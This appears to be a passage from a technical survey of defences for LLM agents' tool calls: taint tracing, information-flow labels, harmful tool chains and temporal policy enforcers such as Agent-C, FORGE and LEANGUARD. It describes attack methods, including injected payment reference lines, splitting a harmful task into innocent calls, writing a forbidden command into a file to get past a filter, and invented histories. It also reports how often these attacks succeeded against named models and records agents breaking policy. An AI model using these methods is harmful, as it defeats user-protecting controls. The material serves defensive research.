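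The text may also influence a decision without supplying any of the values. A poisoned search result might lead the agent to use a different tool. In the refund example, a reference line could lead the agent to believe that another payment was a mistake and should be returned first. The agent would then take a real account number and amount from the bank's own fields, so every check on the arguments' sources would pass.

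Finally, the agent may store the text in its memory and use it in a new session days later. If the label isn't stored with the text, the agent will have no record that the text came from a stranger.

Cai and colleagues built an auditing program, NeuroTaint, to trace such connections. It keeps source labels attached to data that the agent stores. For each sensitive call, it first looks for copied text, then for text with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it gives a language model the agent's history with the suspect text replaced by something neutral, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. If the model answers no, that suggests the suspect text caused the call.

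The test of NeuroTaint covered 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. It found 37 of the 40 cases that required asking what the agent would otherwise have done. Ten of its 13 misses involved reworded content, some of which had been paraphrased several times or held in memory before it was used.

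These are good results on a difficult problem, although the same researchers designed the scenarios and the detector. NeuroTaint also examines a run only after it has finished, which is a larger limitation for a bank. It could help an investigator find which reference line caused a wrong payment, but only after the money had gone.

### Conservative labels

An enforcer that has to decide before the call can assume that untrusted text influenced the model, rather than determine whether it did. Microsoft's FIDES system takes this approach (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

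FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text based on both.

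A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, since nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used. This handles paraphrase and influence alike. After the model has read the thief's reference line, any payment it proposes is untrusted, even if every argument comes from the bank's own fields. Two main rules then apply to tool calls:

- **Integrity:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
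- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The drawback is that one untrusted sentence can block everything that follows. Costa and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
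| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. With label checks, none succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and the rest of FIDES mainly recovers some of the lost usefulness. The travel tasks were the exception, because many of them use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o made mistakes with FIDES's extra mechanisms. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

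The zero depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an injection could appear. A developer who labels a real bank's data has no list of those places. Some fields are easy to label, such as a date that the bank's own system generates, but a sender's display name may look official and still contain whatever the sender typed.

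*Ghost in the Agent* also tested a FIDES-style baseline, which did much worse than NeuroTaint. It raised false alarms in 106 of the 200 harmless scenarios, because it treated a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of a problem. False alarms like these are expected with cautious labels. The baseline also missed 92 of the 200 real cases, which is more surprising, since FIDES's rule for model outputs should catch influence within a session even when the agent copies nothing. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses, so it probably did not reproduce FIDES in full. Even a full version could miss influence that passes through memory, unless the labels were stored with the data.

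### Isolated extraction

FIDES recovers usefulness by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the calls. When a tool returns data that would lower the trust level of the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL, another system for constraining agents, uses the same separation.

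For the refund, the bank could label each payment's sender account number, amount and date as trusted, and its reference line as untrusted. The planning model would then see those three fields for the thief's payment, with a variable name in place of the reference line. It could pick out the friend's payment and refund it without reading the injection.

Some requests depend on the untrusted text. If the user asks for a refund to "the person who paid for the concert tickets", something has to read the reference lines. FIDES can give them to a second model that has no tools and can answer only in a set format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The thief may still fool this model, but can't use it to pass an instruction or a new account number to the planning model.

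The number of possible answers limits how much the attacker can control. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among three payments about 1.6. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept such small answers even when they come from untrusted text. This is reasonable when each option is fairly harmless. But one bit is enough to decide whether a payment goes ahead, so the policy should depend on what the options do as well as how many there are. Costa and colleagues left the set formats out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the formats work.

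Isolation protects a tool call's arguments only if the policy checks them. The planning model can write a trusted call to `send_money` and fill in the recipient from a variable it has never read. If the second model took that account number from a fake invoice, the recipient is untrusted even though the decision to pay is trusted. Costa and colleagues state that the policies in their experiment did not check tool arguments. FIDES can check them individually, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body. A payment tool needs to require that both the recipient and the amount are trusted. The refund meets this requirement because the bank fills in the fields that both values come from, but an agent that pays new suppliers from emailed invoices would have to ask the user each time.

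## How can tool calls that are harmless one by one do harm together?

Suppose every check on the arguments works, and the agent refunds £180 to the friend. A hijacked agent then proposes the same payment again. The recipient and amount still come from the bank's own fields, so the payment passes the same checks and the user loses £180. The second payment is wrong only because the first was already made, and a stateless policy has no record of the first.

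### Why a stateless policy can't forbid a combination

Let *C* be the set of calls that a stateless policy permits, counting the same tool with different arguments as different calls, and let *k* be the size of *C*. The policy permits a sequence whenever it permits each call in it. The permitted sequences of *n* calls are therefore all those that the agent can build from *C*:

number of permitted sequences = *k* × *k* × … × *k* = *kⁿ*

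An agent that can read a private file (R) and send a message to an outsider (S) can make two calls in four possible sequences: RR, RS, SR and SS. Only RS can leak the file, so the ideal policy would permit the other three. But a stateless policy, which judges each call without regard to earlier ones, can block RS only by forbidding either reading or sending altogether, and that leaves just one of the three harmless sequences.

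Forbidding one call to break up a dangerous pair rules out more harmless sequences in longer tasks. With ten permitted calls, a five-step task has 100,000 possible sequences. Forbidding one call leaves 9⁵ = 59,049, and most of the 40,951 lost sequences were harmless.

Tighter rules on arguments sometimes solve the problem. If the agent may send messages only to the user's own address, it can safely read the file first, because S no longer reaches an outsider. This doesn't work when both calls have a legitimate use with exactly the same arguments. The repeated refund is the clearest case, since a policy that judges calls alone must give two identical calls the same answer. (Progent can avoid this by rewriting its rules as the task proceeds, which is a way of keeping state.)

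Cedar, a policy language that Amazon uses to control agents' tool calls, is stateless by design. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that auditors and automated analysis tools rely on this property, so adding memory to a policy can make it harder to audit and analyse.

### Reading private data, then sending a message

A tool that reads files and a tool that makes web requests can each pass a security review, but together they let an agent copy an internal document to an outside server (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*). Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds a third element, text that an attacker can write. The banking assistant already has two of the three when it reads the payment history, which is private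 and contains reference lines written by strangers. An email tool would supply the missing one, a way to send the data out.

One response is to keep such tools out of the same session. Schneider and colleagues built a system that gives every tool a security policy that includes how sensitive its data is and whether that data may leave the organisation. Before a session starts, the system merges the policies of all the requested tools, keeps the strictest setting for each item, and rejects the set if the settings conflict. It has to check the whole set because three tools can conflict even when every pair is compatible. For example, if one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, each pair shares a zone but no zone allows all three.

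The researchers tried this on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The stricter of two settings rejected 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples. The looser setting, which lets a tool handle data above its own clearance as long as the data stays inside the organisation, rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures count every possible combination, so they don't show how many real tasks would fail. They do suggest that banning whole combinations can block harmless tasks. For example, a user might be unable to have the agent read last month's payments and email a summary to an accountant, even though whether this does harm depends on the order of the calls and who receives the email.

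### Writing a file, then running it

Zha and colleagues describe an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool rejects any command whose text contains a forbidden operation. It doesn't check the contents of files that the command runs, so an attacker can have the agent write the operation into a file and then run the file. Forbidding more operations wouldn't help, because the operation never appears in the command's text.

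An enforcer with memory could block any call that runs a file the agent wrote during the task. That rule would suit a banking assistant, but a coding agent routinely writes and runs programs, so a sandbox is more practical for it.

Another example involves a browser tool. The agent opens an attacker's web page, clicks the page's file-selection button and uploads a file from the user's computer. In an isolated test, a local file reached the attacker's page this way. The tool's maker at first judged the report to be outside its security scope, but about two weeks later it fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file paths. Developers should look for a fix like this before they start tracking whole sequences, because it limits what a single call can do and doesn't require a record of earlier calls.

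### Deleting the last copy

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything. Finally, the user says the disk is nearly full and asks the agent to delete all archives. Each request is routine, but after the last one no copy of the document is left.

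A fixed order of tools wouldn't prevent this loss, because deleting the archives first and the original afterwards would also destroy the document. The enforcer needs a record that the archive and the original hold the same document, and that one of them has already been deleted.

### How common are harmful chains?

Zha and colleagues built a scanner, SCAN-MCP, to look for harmful chains of tools, and ran it on 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. A language model reads the tools' code and judges whether the output or side effect of one tool could feed another on the same server. Ordinary code then keeps only chains of up to four tools that start from untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation, such as running a command. For each remaining chain, a model writes a test case that specifies the expected harm.

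At this point, the reported flaw is untested. It counts as confirmed only if a person reproduces the stated harm on an isolated machine. The researchers ran this check on a random sample of 100 servers.

| Type of flaw | Reported on all 10,121 servers | Reported on the 100 sampled servers | Confirmed on the 100 sampled servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of tools | 8,422 | 20 | 19 |
| Single tool | 18,701 | 130 | 105 |

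For the 19 confirmed chains, the researchers also ran the last tool alone, with the same starting conditions and several kinds of input. It never produced the harm, which is good evidence that the harm came from the combination of tools.

A check of 20 of the 8,422 reported chains confirmed 19, but this sample is too small and narrow to conclude that 95% of all the reports are real. The true share could plausibly be as low as 75%. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers, and the sample included no reports from servers with 50 or more tools, which produced 31% of all reports. Grouping similar reports also reduces the total to 6,848.

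However, SCAN-MCP misses some chains. When the researchers switched off its filters, they confirmed 27 in the same sample, but had to check 96 reports. The scanner also does not cover chains that cross from one server to another, although many agents connect to several.

The share of flaws that need more than one tool is uncertain. In the sample, 19 of 124 confirmed flaws (15%) did. Schneider and colleagues cite automated tests of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 flaws (83%) did. The two studies used different methods on different software. Whatever the share, a scanner that examines each tool separately can't be expected to find these flaws. Three existing scanners reported no chains on the 100 servers.

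Zha and colleagues' analysts made the calls themselves. Their results show that calling these tools in a certain order can do harm, but not that an agent's model would call them in that order.

### Will an agent make the calls?

Li and colleagues tested this with 483 chains of tool calls in simulated banks, offices, travel agencies and other settings. Their agents ran on eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. On average, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first attempt and 91.2% within three attempts. The lowest success rate within three attempts was 77.8%, for Magistral-Small, which seems not to have been capable enough to finish some of the tasks. The models explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

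These rates depend on generous assumptions about the attacker, who is the user or somebody with access to the user's account, and who types requests directly to the agent. The attacker knows which tools the agent has, what data it can reach and how the environment is set up. They can also supply an invented conversation in which the agent has apparently carried out every step except the last. The experiment therefore tested only whether the agent would take the final step.

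A single request without the invented history still succeeded in 72.8% of the 390 cases used for this comparison, while the full attack succeeded in 95.1%. The full attack also allowed more attempts, so the history may explain only part of the gap.

Less informed attackers succeeded much less often. In a smaller test with real file and browser tools, the attacker saw only the tools' schemas and had to discover everything else by using the tools. The attack on GPT-4.1 succeeded 35.5% of the time across 32 tasks with a prepared chain, but only 12.5% of the time when the attacker had to improvise.

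GPT-4.1 also planned the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded, and the researchers ran each experiment once. Small differences between the figures may be noise, but the gap between informed and uninformed attackers is too large to dismiss easily.

### Warning the model

Li and colleagues then added different safety instructions to GPT-4.1's prompt. The table shows the attack success rate after one attempt and after three.

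| Addition to the prompt | After one attempt | After three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Markers that set the user's text apart | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| List of ten common failures to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Instruction to summarise what the user is after | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Instruction to weigh harms against benefits | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

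Weighing harms against benefits lowered the attack success rate by almost 29 percentage points at first, but by less than 7 after three attempts, because the attacker rephrased the request until the model agreed. ToolShield's guidelines lost less of their effect, perhaps because they came from attacks in the same environments. A newly deployed agent would have no record of such attacks to learn from.

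Attackers who knew the exact wording of the defence did 7 to 10 points worse. They began to argue around the instruction, which made the conversation less natural and gave the target model more reason to refuse. The drop is probably due more to the limits of the attacker model than to the strength of the warnings, because a better attacker could have ignored the extra information.

Newer models were not clearly safer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, ran a similar attack with up to 20 turns of conversation, again with the user as the attacker. They also tried a safety reminder in the prompt and Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests for harmful content. These are the success rates:

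| Model | No defence | Safety reminder | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

Llama Guard helped most, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. Claude's results show that a model can be good at recognising a harmful request and still miss the same harm when it is split across several calls. Users who tried to persuade Claude to do the whole malicious task succeeded 27.2% of the time, but when they split the task into innocent-looking calls, they succeeded 73.3% of the time. Injections that tried to add a malicious task to the user's own never worked, although planting false entries in the agent's stored memory did in 38.8% of cases.

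Later models differ widely. *CompoSkill* (2026) tested chains of three skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. Each skill had passed a security scanner on its own. On one agent platform, DeepSeek-V4 assembled the dangerous chain in 64.1% of cases and completed the harm in 45.6%. GPT-5.4 assembled such chains less often, so some newer models may be getting more cautious.

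These experiments measure how well a model can protect the user by itself, with no enforcer between the agent and its tools. Most of the models tested provided little protection.

### What a policy has to be able to express

An enforcer needs a stateful policy to stop these chains. InfoQ lists three kinds of rule that companies want but a stateless policy can't express: requiring approval before an action, blocking outside contact after the agent has handled confidential data, and limiting a running total. Engineers call these temporal rules.

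A precedence rule requires one event to come before another. In the refund example, the agent must list the transactions before it pays anyone. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a banking agent that needs an adviser's approval for any trade above $25,000. Each approval covers one trade, so the enforcer must also track whether the agent has already used it.

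A rule that forbids certain calls after a given event would let the banking assistant send emails until it has read the payment history, and then block messages to outsiders. Such rules predate AI agents. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides on computer security, lists a ban on sending messages after reading a certain file as one of the rules that a monitor can enforce. The same kind of rule is needed to stop an agent from running a file it has just written, or from deleting the archive of a document whose original is gone. In those cases, the monitor must also recognise that two calls concern the same file or document.

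A limit on totals counts the agent's earlier calls along with the new one. With a cap of £500 on each payment and no limit on the total, a hijacked agent can take £5,000 in ten payments. In AWS's example, the limit is $60,000 per session. Trades of $15,000 and $22,000 go through, but the enforcer blocks a third trade, of $30,000, because the total would reach $67,000. In the refund case, a limit of one repayment for each payment received would have stopped the second £180 repayment.

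## How are fixed rules about the order of tool calls written and enforced?

A shop knows in advance what its customer-service agent is for, so it can set many rules about the sequence of tool calls before any customer writes in. The agent must identify the customer before it opens an order, get a "yes" before it changes one, and refund each return only once. An enforcer that keeps a record of earlier calls can apply such rules to every conversation, and Amazon's AgentCore, described in the previous section, is a commercial product that does this. Writing rules that match what the shop intended is harder than enforcing them.

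### What a monitor can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the theoretical limits in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), long before language-model agents existed. Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if every breach happens at a definite point, after which nothing can put it right. If *P* is the set of permitted runs, then for every forbidden run σ there must be a step *i* such that

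σ₁ … σᵢ, followed by any continuation at all, is outside *P*

The rule "never open an order before identifying the customer" meets this condition, because identifying the customer afterwards doesn't undo the breach. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. The rule "every approved refund is eventually paid", which they call a liveness property, doesn't meet it, because an agent that hasn't paid yet might still pay at the next step. The monitor has no forbidden call to block, and blocking calls can't make the agent pay. Adding a deadline gives the monitor a definite breach to detect, but detecting it doesn't get the refund paid.

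Developers can often get around this limit by making the required step a precondition for something the agent will try to do later. A shop can't force its agent to record a returned item, but it can refuse every refund until the agent has recorded one.

Some policies can't be enforced for a different reason. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the agent would have written without the secret, and an enforcer can't determine that by watching a single run. It has to use a stricter rule instead, such as FIDES's cautious labels.

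### From a sentence to a formula

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues tested it on the shop and airline tasks in τ-bench. The shop's written policy tells the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else.

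In Agent-C, a developer writes this as a `before` rule with four parts. For opening an order, they are:

- **The restricted call:** `get_order_details`, for any order.
- **When the restriction applies:** always.
- **The call that must come earlier:** `find_user_id_by_email`.
- **The conditions:** the lookup found a customer, the order exists, and it belongs to that customer.

The condition about ownership reflects another sentence in the policy, which forbids the agent to help with anyone else's orders. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic. Leaving out the checks that the customer and the order exist, the result is:

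for every *t*: tool(*t*) = `get_order_details` ⇒ there is a *t*′ < *t* such that tool(*t*′) = `find_user_id_by_email` and output(*t*′) = owner(order(*t*))

The language has similar forms for a call that must follow another and for a sequence of calls. A developer can also forbid a sequence by negating it. For example, a rule that no refund may follow an earlier refund of the same order would stop the repeated refund from the previous section. But the published language can't add up amounts over a whole run, so it can't express a limit on the session's total.

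### One refused call and one permitted call

Agent-C keeps a trace of the run that records each call's tool, arguments, and result, along with any facts the rules need from the shop's database. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If none could, the call is a definite breach in Schneider's sense, and Agent-C blocks it.

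In one test, a customer gave a name, a postcode and an order number, and asked to exchange two kettles. The model, Qwen3-8B, tried to open the order immediately. The table shows this attempt, which was refused, and the one that followed.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Trace so far | Empty | Step 1: lookup by name and postcode, which returned the customer's ID |
| Proposed call | `get_order_details` | `get_order_details` |
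| Earlier lookup | None | Step 1 |
| Owner of the order | No identified customer to compare | Same as the customer in step 1 |
| Solver's answer | No continuation satisfies the rule | The rule can still be satisfied |
| Outcome | Refused | Permitted |

The full policy accepts either kind of lookup, so the rule needs a second branch for names and postcodes. Checking the sequence of calls is not enough by itself. In another test, a customer gave correct identity details and then asked to return a laptop from someone else's order. Agent-C refused to open the order because it didn't belong to that customer.

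When Agent-C rejects a call, it has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, it can control text generation directly, so it deletes the rejected call back to the tool's name, makes the same choice less likely and lets the model continue from there. Commercial providers don't reveal the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the shop's tasks with the first method and 36.5% with the second. After repeated rejections, Agent-C stops retrying and adds an error message to the context.

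Agent-C can't guarantee liveness, meaning that the agent will eventually take a required action. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Opening a file always passes the check, because the agent might still close it later. If the model tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C adds an "end" marker to the trace, and the solver then finds that the rule can't be satisfied. Agent-C can only end the run with an error, so its proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally.

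### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues used the 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks and added 34 in which a dishonest customer asks for something the policy forbids. Across all 199 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without Agent-C, and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both figures rose to 100%. The paper also reports that utility on the ordinary tasks rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

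The results for each domain vary much more. The first two columns of figures show how often the model kept to the rules without Agent-C.

| Model and domain | Conformance, ordinary customers | Conformance, dishonest customers | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
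| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Without Agent-C, Claude kept to the rules with only four of the shop's 17 dishonest customers, and five of the 17 got what they wanted, compared with none when Agent-C was used. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better without Agent-C.

The paper's overall utility figures don't match its results by domain. Weighting the domains by their number of tasks gives an increase from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The gain is still about three percentage points, but part of it may come from how the paper defines utility. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and breaks no rule, and Agent-C prevents rule violations. The gain therefore doesn't prove that more customers got what they legitimately asked for.

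The 100% score measures conformity with the written rules. Agent-C checks those rules before every call, so working software should score 100% even if the rules are wrong. For example, the shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal version printed in the paper accepts the original method or any payment ID that contains the text "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. Unless another rule or the refund tool makes that check, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as compliant.

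### Rules about causes instead of a list

A trace lists calls in the order they happened, and when several agents work at once, checking that order alone can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a supervisor approves one agent's refund, and a second agent then proposes a different refund. The approval comes before both payments in the trace, so a rule that requires only an earlier approval would permit both.

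*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records events as a graph instead of a list. Each message, tool call and result is a node, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. A rule can then require an approval among the events that led to a particular payment. A list could also link an approval to its payment if every event carried the right label, but the developer would have to anticipate which labels the rules need.

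The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A rule can refer to its own conclusion, so FORGE can follow influence through any number of steps:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input.
- An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event.
- Deny an external message if it is tainted and also depends on a secret.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule on a group of five agents that look for links between drugs and health outcomes. The rule required an agent to get a supervisor's approval in its current session before querying a US government database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. They reached the right conclusion in all 15 runs in both cases.

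In another rule that uses the precondition trick, FORGE blocks a coding agent from publishing code until it has passed a security scan run after the latest edit. In one demonstration, the agent had written a search function with an SQL injection flaw. FORGE blocked the agent from publishing it, so the agent ran the scanner, which found the flaw. The agent then fixed the code, repeated the scan and published. FORGE can also add up quantities, so a second rule blocks further edits once the unscanned changes exceed 1,000 lines. The same feature could limit the total refunds in a session.

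The graph is less informative when there is only one agent. Like FIDES, FORGE assumes that everything in a model's context may have influenced its output. The graph of a single conversation therefore contains little more information than a list would, and rules based on influence alone block many calls. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o and a prompt that repeated the user's request after each batch of results, a FIDES-style policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.6% but reduced utility from 83.7% to 33.2%. With a policy that also checked where individual arguments came from, utility was 62.5% and the attack success rate was 0.9%.

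FORGE did better on customer service. The researchers ran 164 shop and airline tasks from τ²-bench four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The agents still succeeded in 52 of the 68 airline runs that contained a refusal, and in 108 of the 131 such shop runs.

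However, task success is a poor measure of whether an agent calls tools in the right order, because the benchmark mostly checks the final database. In 17 of the shop runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, and 13 of those runs got full marks.

### Proving that the enforcer follows its rules

An enforcer is a program, so it may have bugs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. LEANGUARD's rules can check whether something happened earlier, whether it was true at the previous relevant event, or whether a condition has held ever since some event. A developer can restrict each check to one customer or one order, so that reading order A doesn't count as reading order B.

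There are three kinds of rule. A permit makes a call eligible, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules a call out. The decision is:

allow ⇔ at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no check produced an error

The last condition matters when data is missing. If the enforcer treated a check it could not complete as "false", a rule such as "the account is not frozen" could pass because the account's status was unavailable.

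Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, the program's decision matches the logical meaning of the rules. Lean checks the proof once, when a developer builds the policy, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a proof at each call. The proof doesn't establish whether the rules are sensible. It also depends, as FORGE does, on every important call passing through the enforcer and on the recorded facts being true.

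The tests ran five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls in two conditions, one with an explanation of each refusal and one without. The table shows four overlapping types of stopped calls.

| Type of forbidden call | Calls stopped | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | 572 | Changing a record without the customer's confirmation |
| Invalid call | 551 | A telecom agent calling a tool on the customer's own device |
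| Wrong order | 411 | Acting before identifying the customer or reading the record |
| Outright ban | 313 | Cancelling a booking that the airline's policy makes final |

LEANGUARD also stopped calls that conflicted with the current state, such as cancelling a flight that had already left.

These counts overstate the harm prevented. When the same models ran without LEANGUARD, at least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed something. The 1,702 stopped calls come from twice as many runs and include malformed calls and calls that would only have read data. Of the 411 calls in the wrong order, 164 broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's policy.

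Average task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LEANGUARD only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also told the agent which rule had failed and what to do about it. The drop to 70.9% was not statistically significant. On DTap, a prompt injection benchmark, the agents had permission only to read. LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of them involve making changes.

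The researchers also wrote a search procedure that looks for a permitted call close to the refused one, along with a proof that the rules allow it. It found such a call for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by argument values. LEANGUARD doesn't yet use this search while an agent is running. Someone also has to define which changes to a call preserve the user's intention.

### Turning a written policy into rules

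Encoding LEANGUARD's shop, airline and telecom policies took 45 rules and 583 lines of code. An AI tool drafted the rules from the written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. NOMOS (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates most of that review.

NOMOS splits the written policy into clauses, has a language model draft rules for them several times, and keeps drafts that recur often enough. Ordinary code then checks each draft against the tools' schemas and turns those that pass into an enforcer. The enforcer doesn't use a model while the agent is running, so each decision takes microseconds. It accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't meet a requirement for the customer's agreement just by stating that the customer has agreed.

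The drafts contained some serious defects. The clause about identifying the customer before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two lookup tools it needed to do so. In Agent-C's notation, the faulty rule would be:

for every *t*: any call at *t* ⇒ there is a *t*′ < *t* such that the call at *t*′ identified the customer

The first call of a conversation can never satisfy this rule. An agent that makes no calls does comply with it, so the rule isn't contradictory, and a developer who only tests whether all the rules can hold at once would miss the problem.

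Another draft required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. Others referred to arguments that a tool doesn't have, or to tools that don't exist. NOMOS repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 airline drafts and 13% of the 53 shop drafts for structural defects like these. It dropped a few more because the model didn't produce them consistently. Only 10 airline rules and five shop rules remained, so these two problems account for only part of the losses.

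Using a frontier model instead of a weaker one reduced the problem, but six of its 91 drafts still used an argument that the tool doesn't take, and one of its finished rules could never be satisfied. When Yu and colleagues skipped the automatic checks, most of the resulting rules didn't work in either domain.

On τ²-bench, the checks reduced the share of the agent's data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The agent ran on an open-weight Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. The airline's starting figure drops to 36.8% if the policy is read as allowing a single confirmation to cover a batch of changes.

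These figures look worse than Agent-C's 100%, but they come from a harder test. Yu and colleagues compared the agent's calls with a separate reference version of the policy, so breaking a clause that was missing from the compiled rules could still count as a violation.

### Tests that miss a bad rule

Checks on a rule's structure can't reveal one that is well formed but wrong. NOMOS therefore also replays its rules over recorded conversations in which an unprotected agent completed the task. If a rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to some tool in those successful runs, NOMOS flags it. During development, this exposed a rule that refused 95.9% of such calls. The threshold is lenient, however. One rule in the final tests refused five of six calls to a tool and still passed. (Some of those calls may really have broken the policy, since a successful run isn't necessarily a compliant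 one.)

Palumbo and colleagues describe a more elaborate test for policies that a model has translated into Datalog. The translator numbers the policy's requirements and links each one to at least one rule, and each rule to a requirement. A model then describes each rule in plain English without seeing the original text, so the two versions can be compared. The last step compares the rules' decisions in recorded conversations with those of a language model that has read the written policy.

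All ten translated airline policies agreed with that judge on every recorded decision. But on three new tasks, run five times each, the success rate under these policies ranged from 53% to 100%, compared with 100% under a handwritten policy.

For the five policies from the final version of the process, seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the enforcer blocked a legitimate cancellation. The airline accepts several grounds for cancelling, and the customer's reason matters only if the customer is relying on travel insurance, but the faulty translation required an acceptable reason every time. The recorded conversations contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all three improper, so a rule forbidding every cancellation would have agreed with the judge just as well.

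For each restricted tool, the test set should include both calls that the rule must permit and calls that it must refuse. A developer can write either kind by hand if the recordings have none.

Rules can also be too permissive, and tests with honest customers are unlikely to reveal that. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set of rules for Agent-C. With Qwen3-8B on the shop's ordinary tasks, these rules scored the same as the handwritten ones, with 100% conformance and 42.1% utility. But the handwritten rule for opening a customer's profile requires the agent to have identified that customer, while the generated rule, as printed, only requires it to have identified some customer, so it would let the agent open one customer's profile for another. Kamath and colleagues describe both as correct.

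Handwritten rules have gaps too. FORGE's airline rules accept a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, without tying it to a particular booking, so a "yes" to one change could also authorise another. LEANGUARD's rules tie each confirmation to one exact proposal and let the agent use it only once. FORGE's rules also leave out the instruction in the τ²-bench policies to make one tool call at a time. With FORGE running, the airline agents made several calls together in 34% of the turns in which they used tools.

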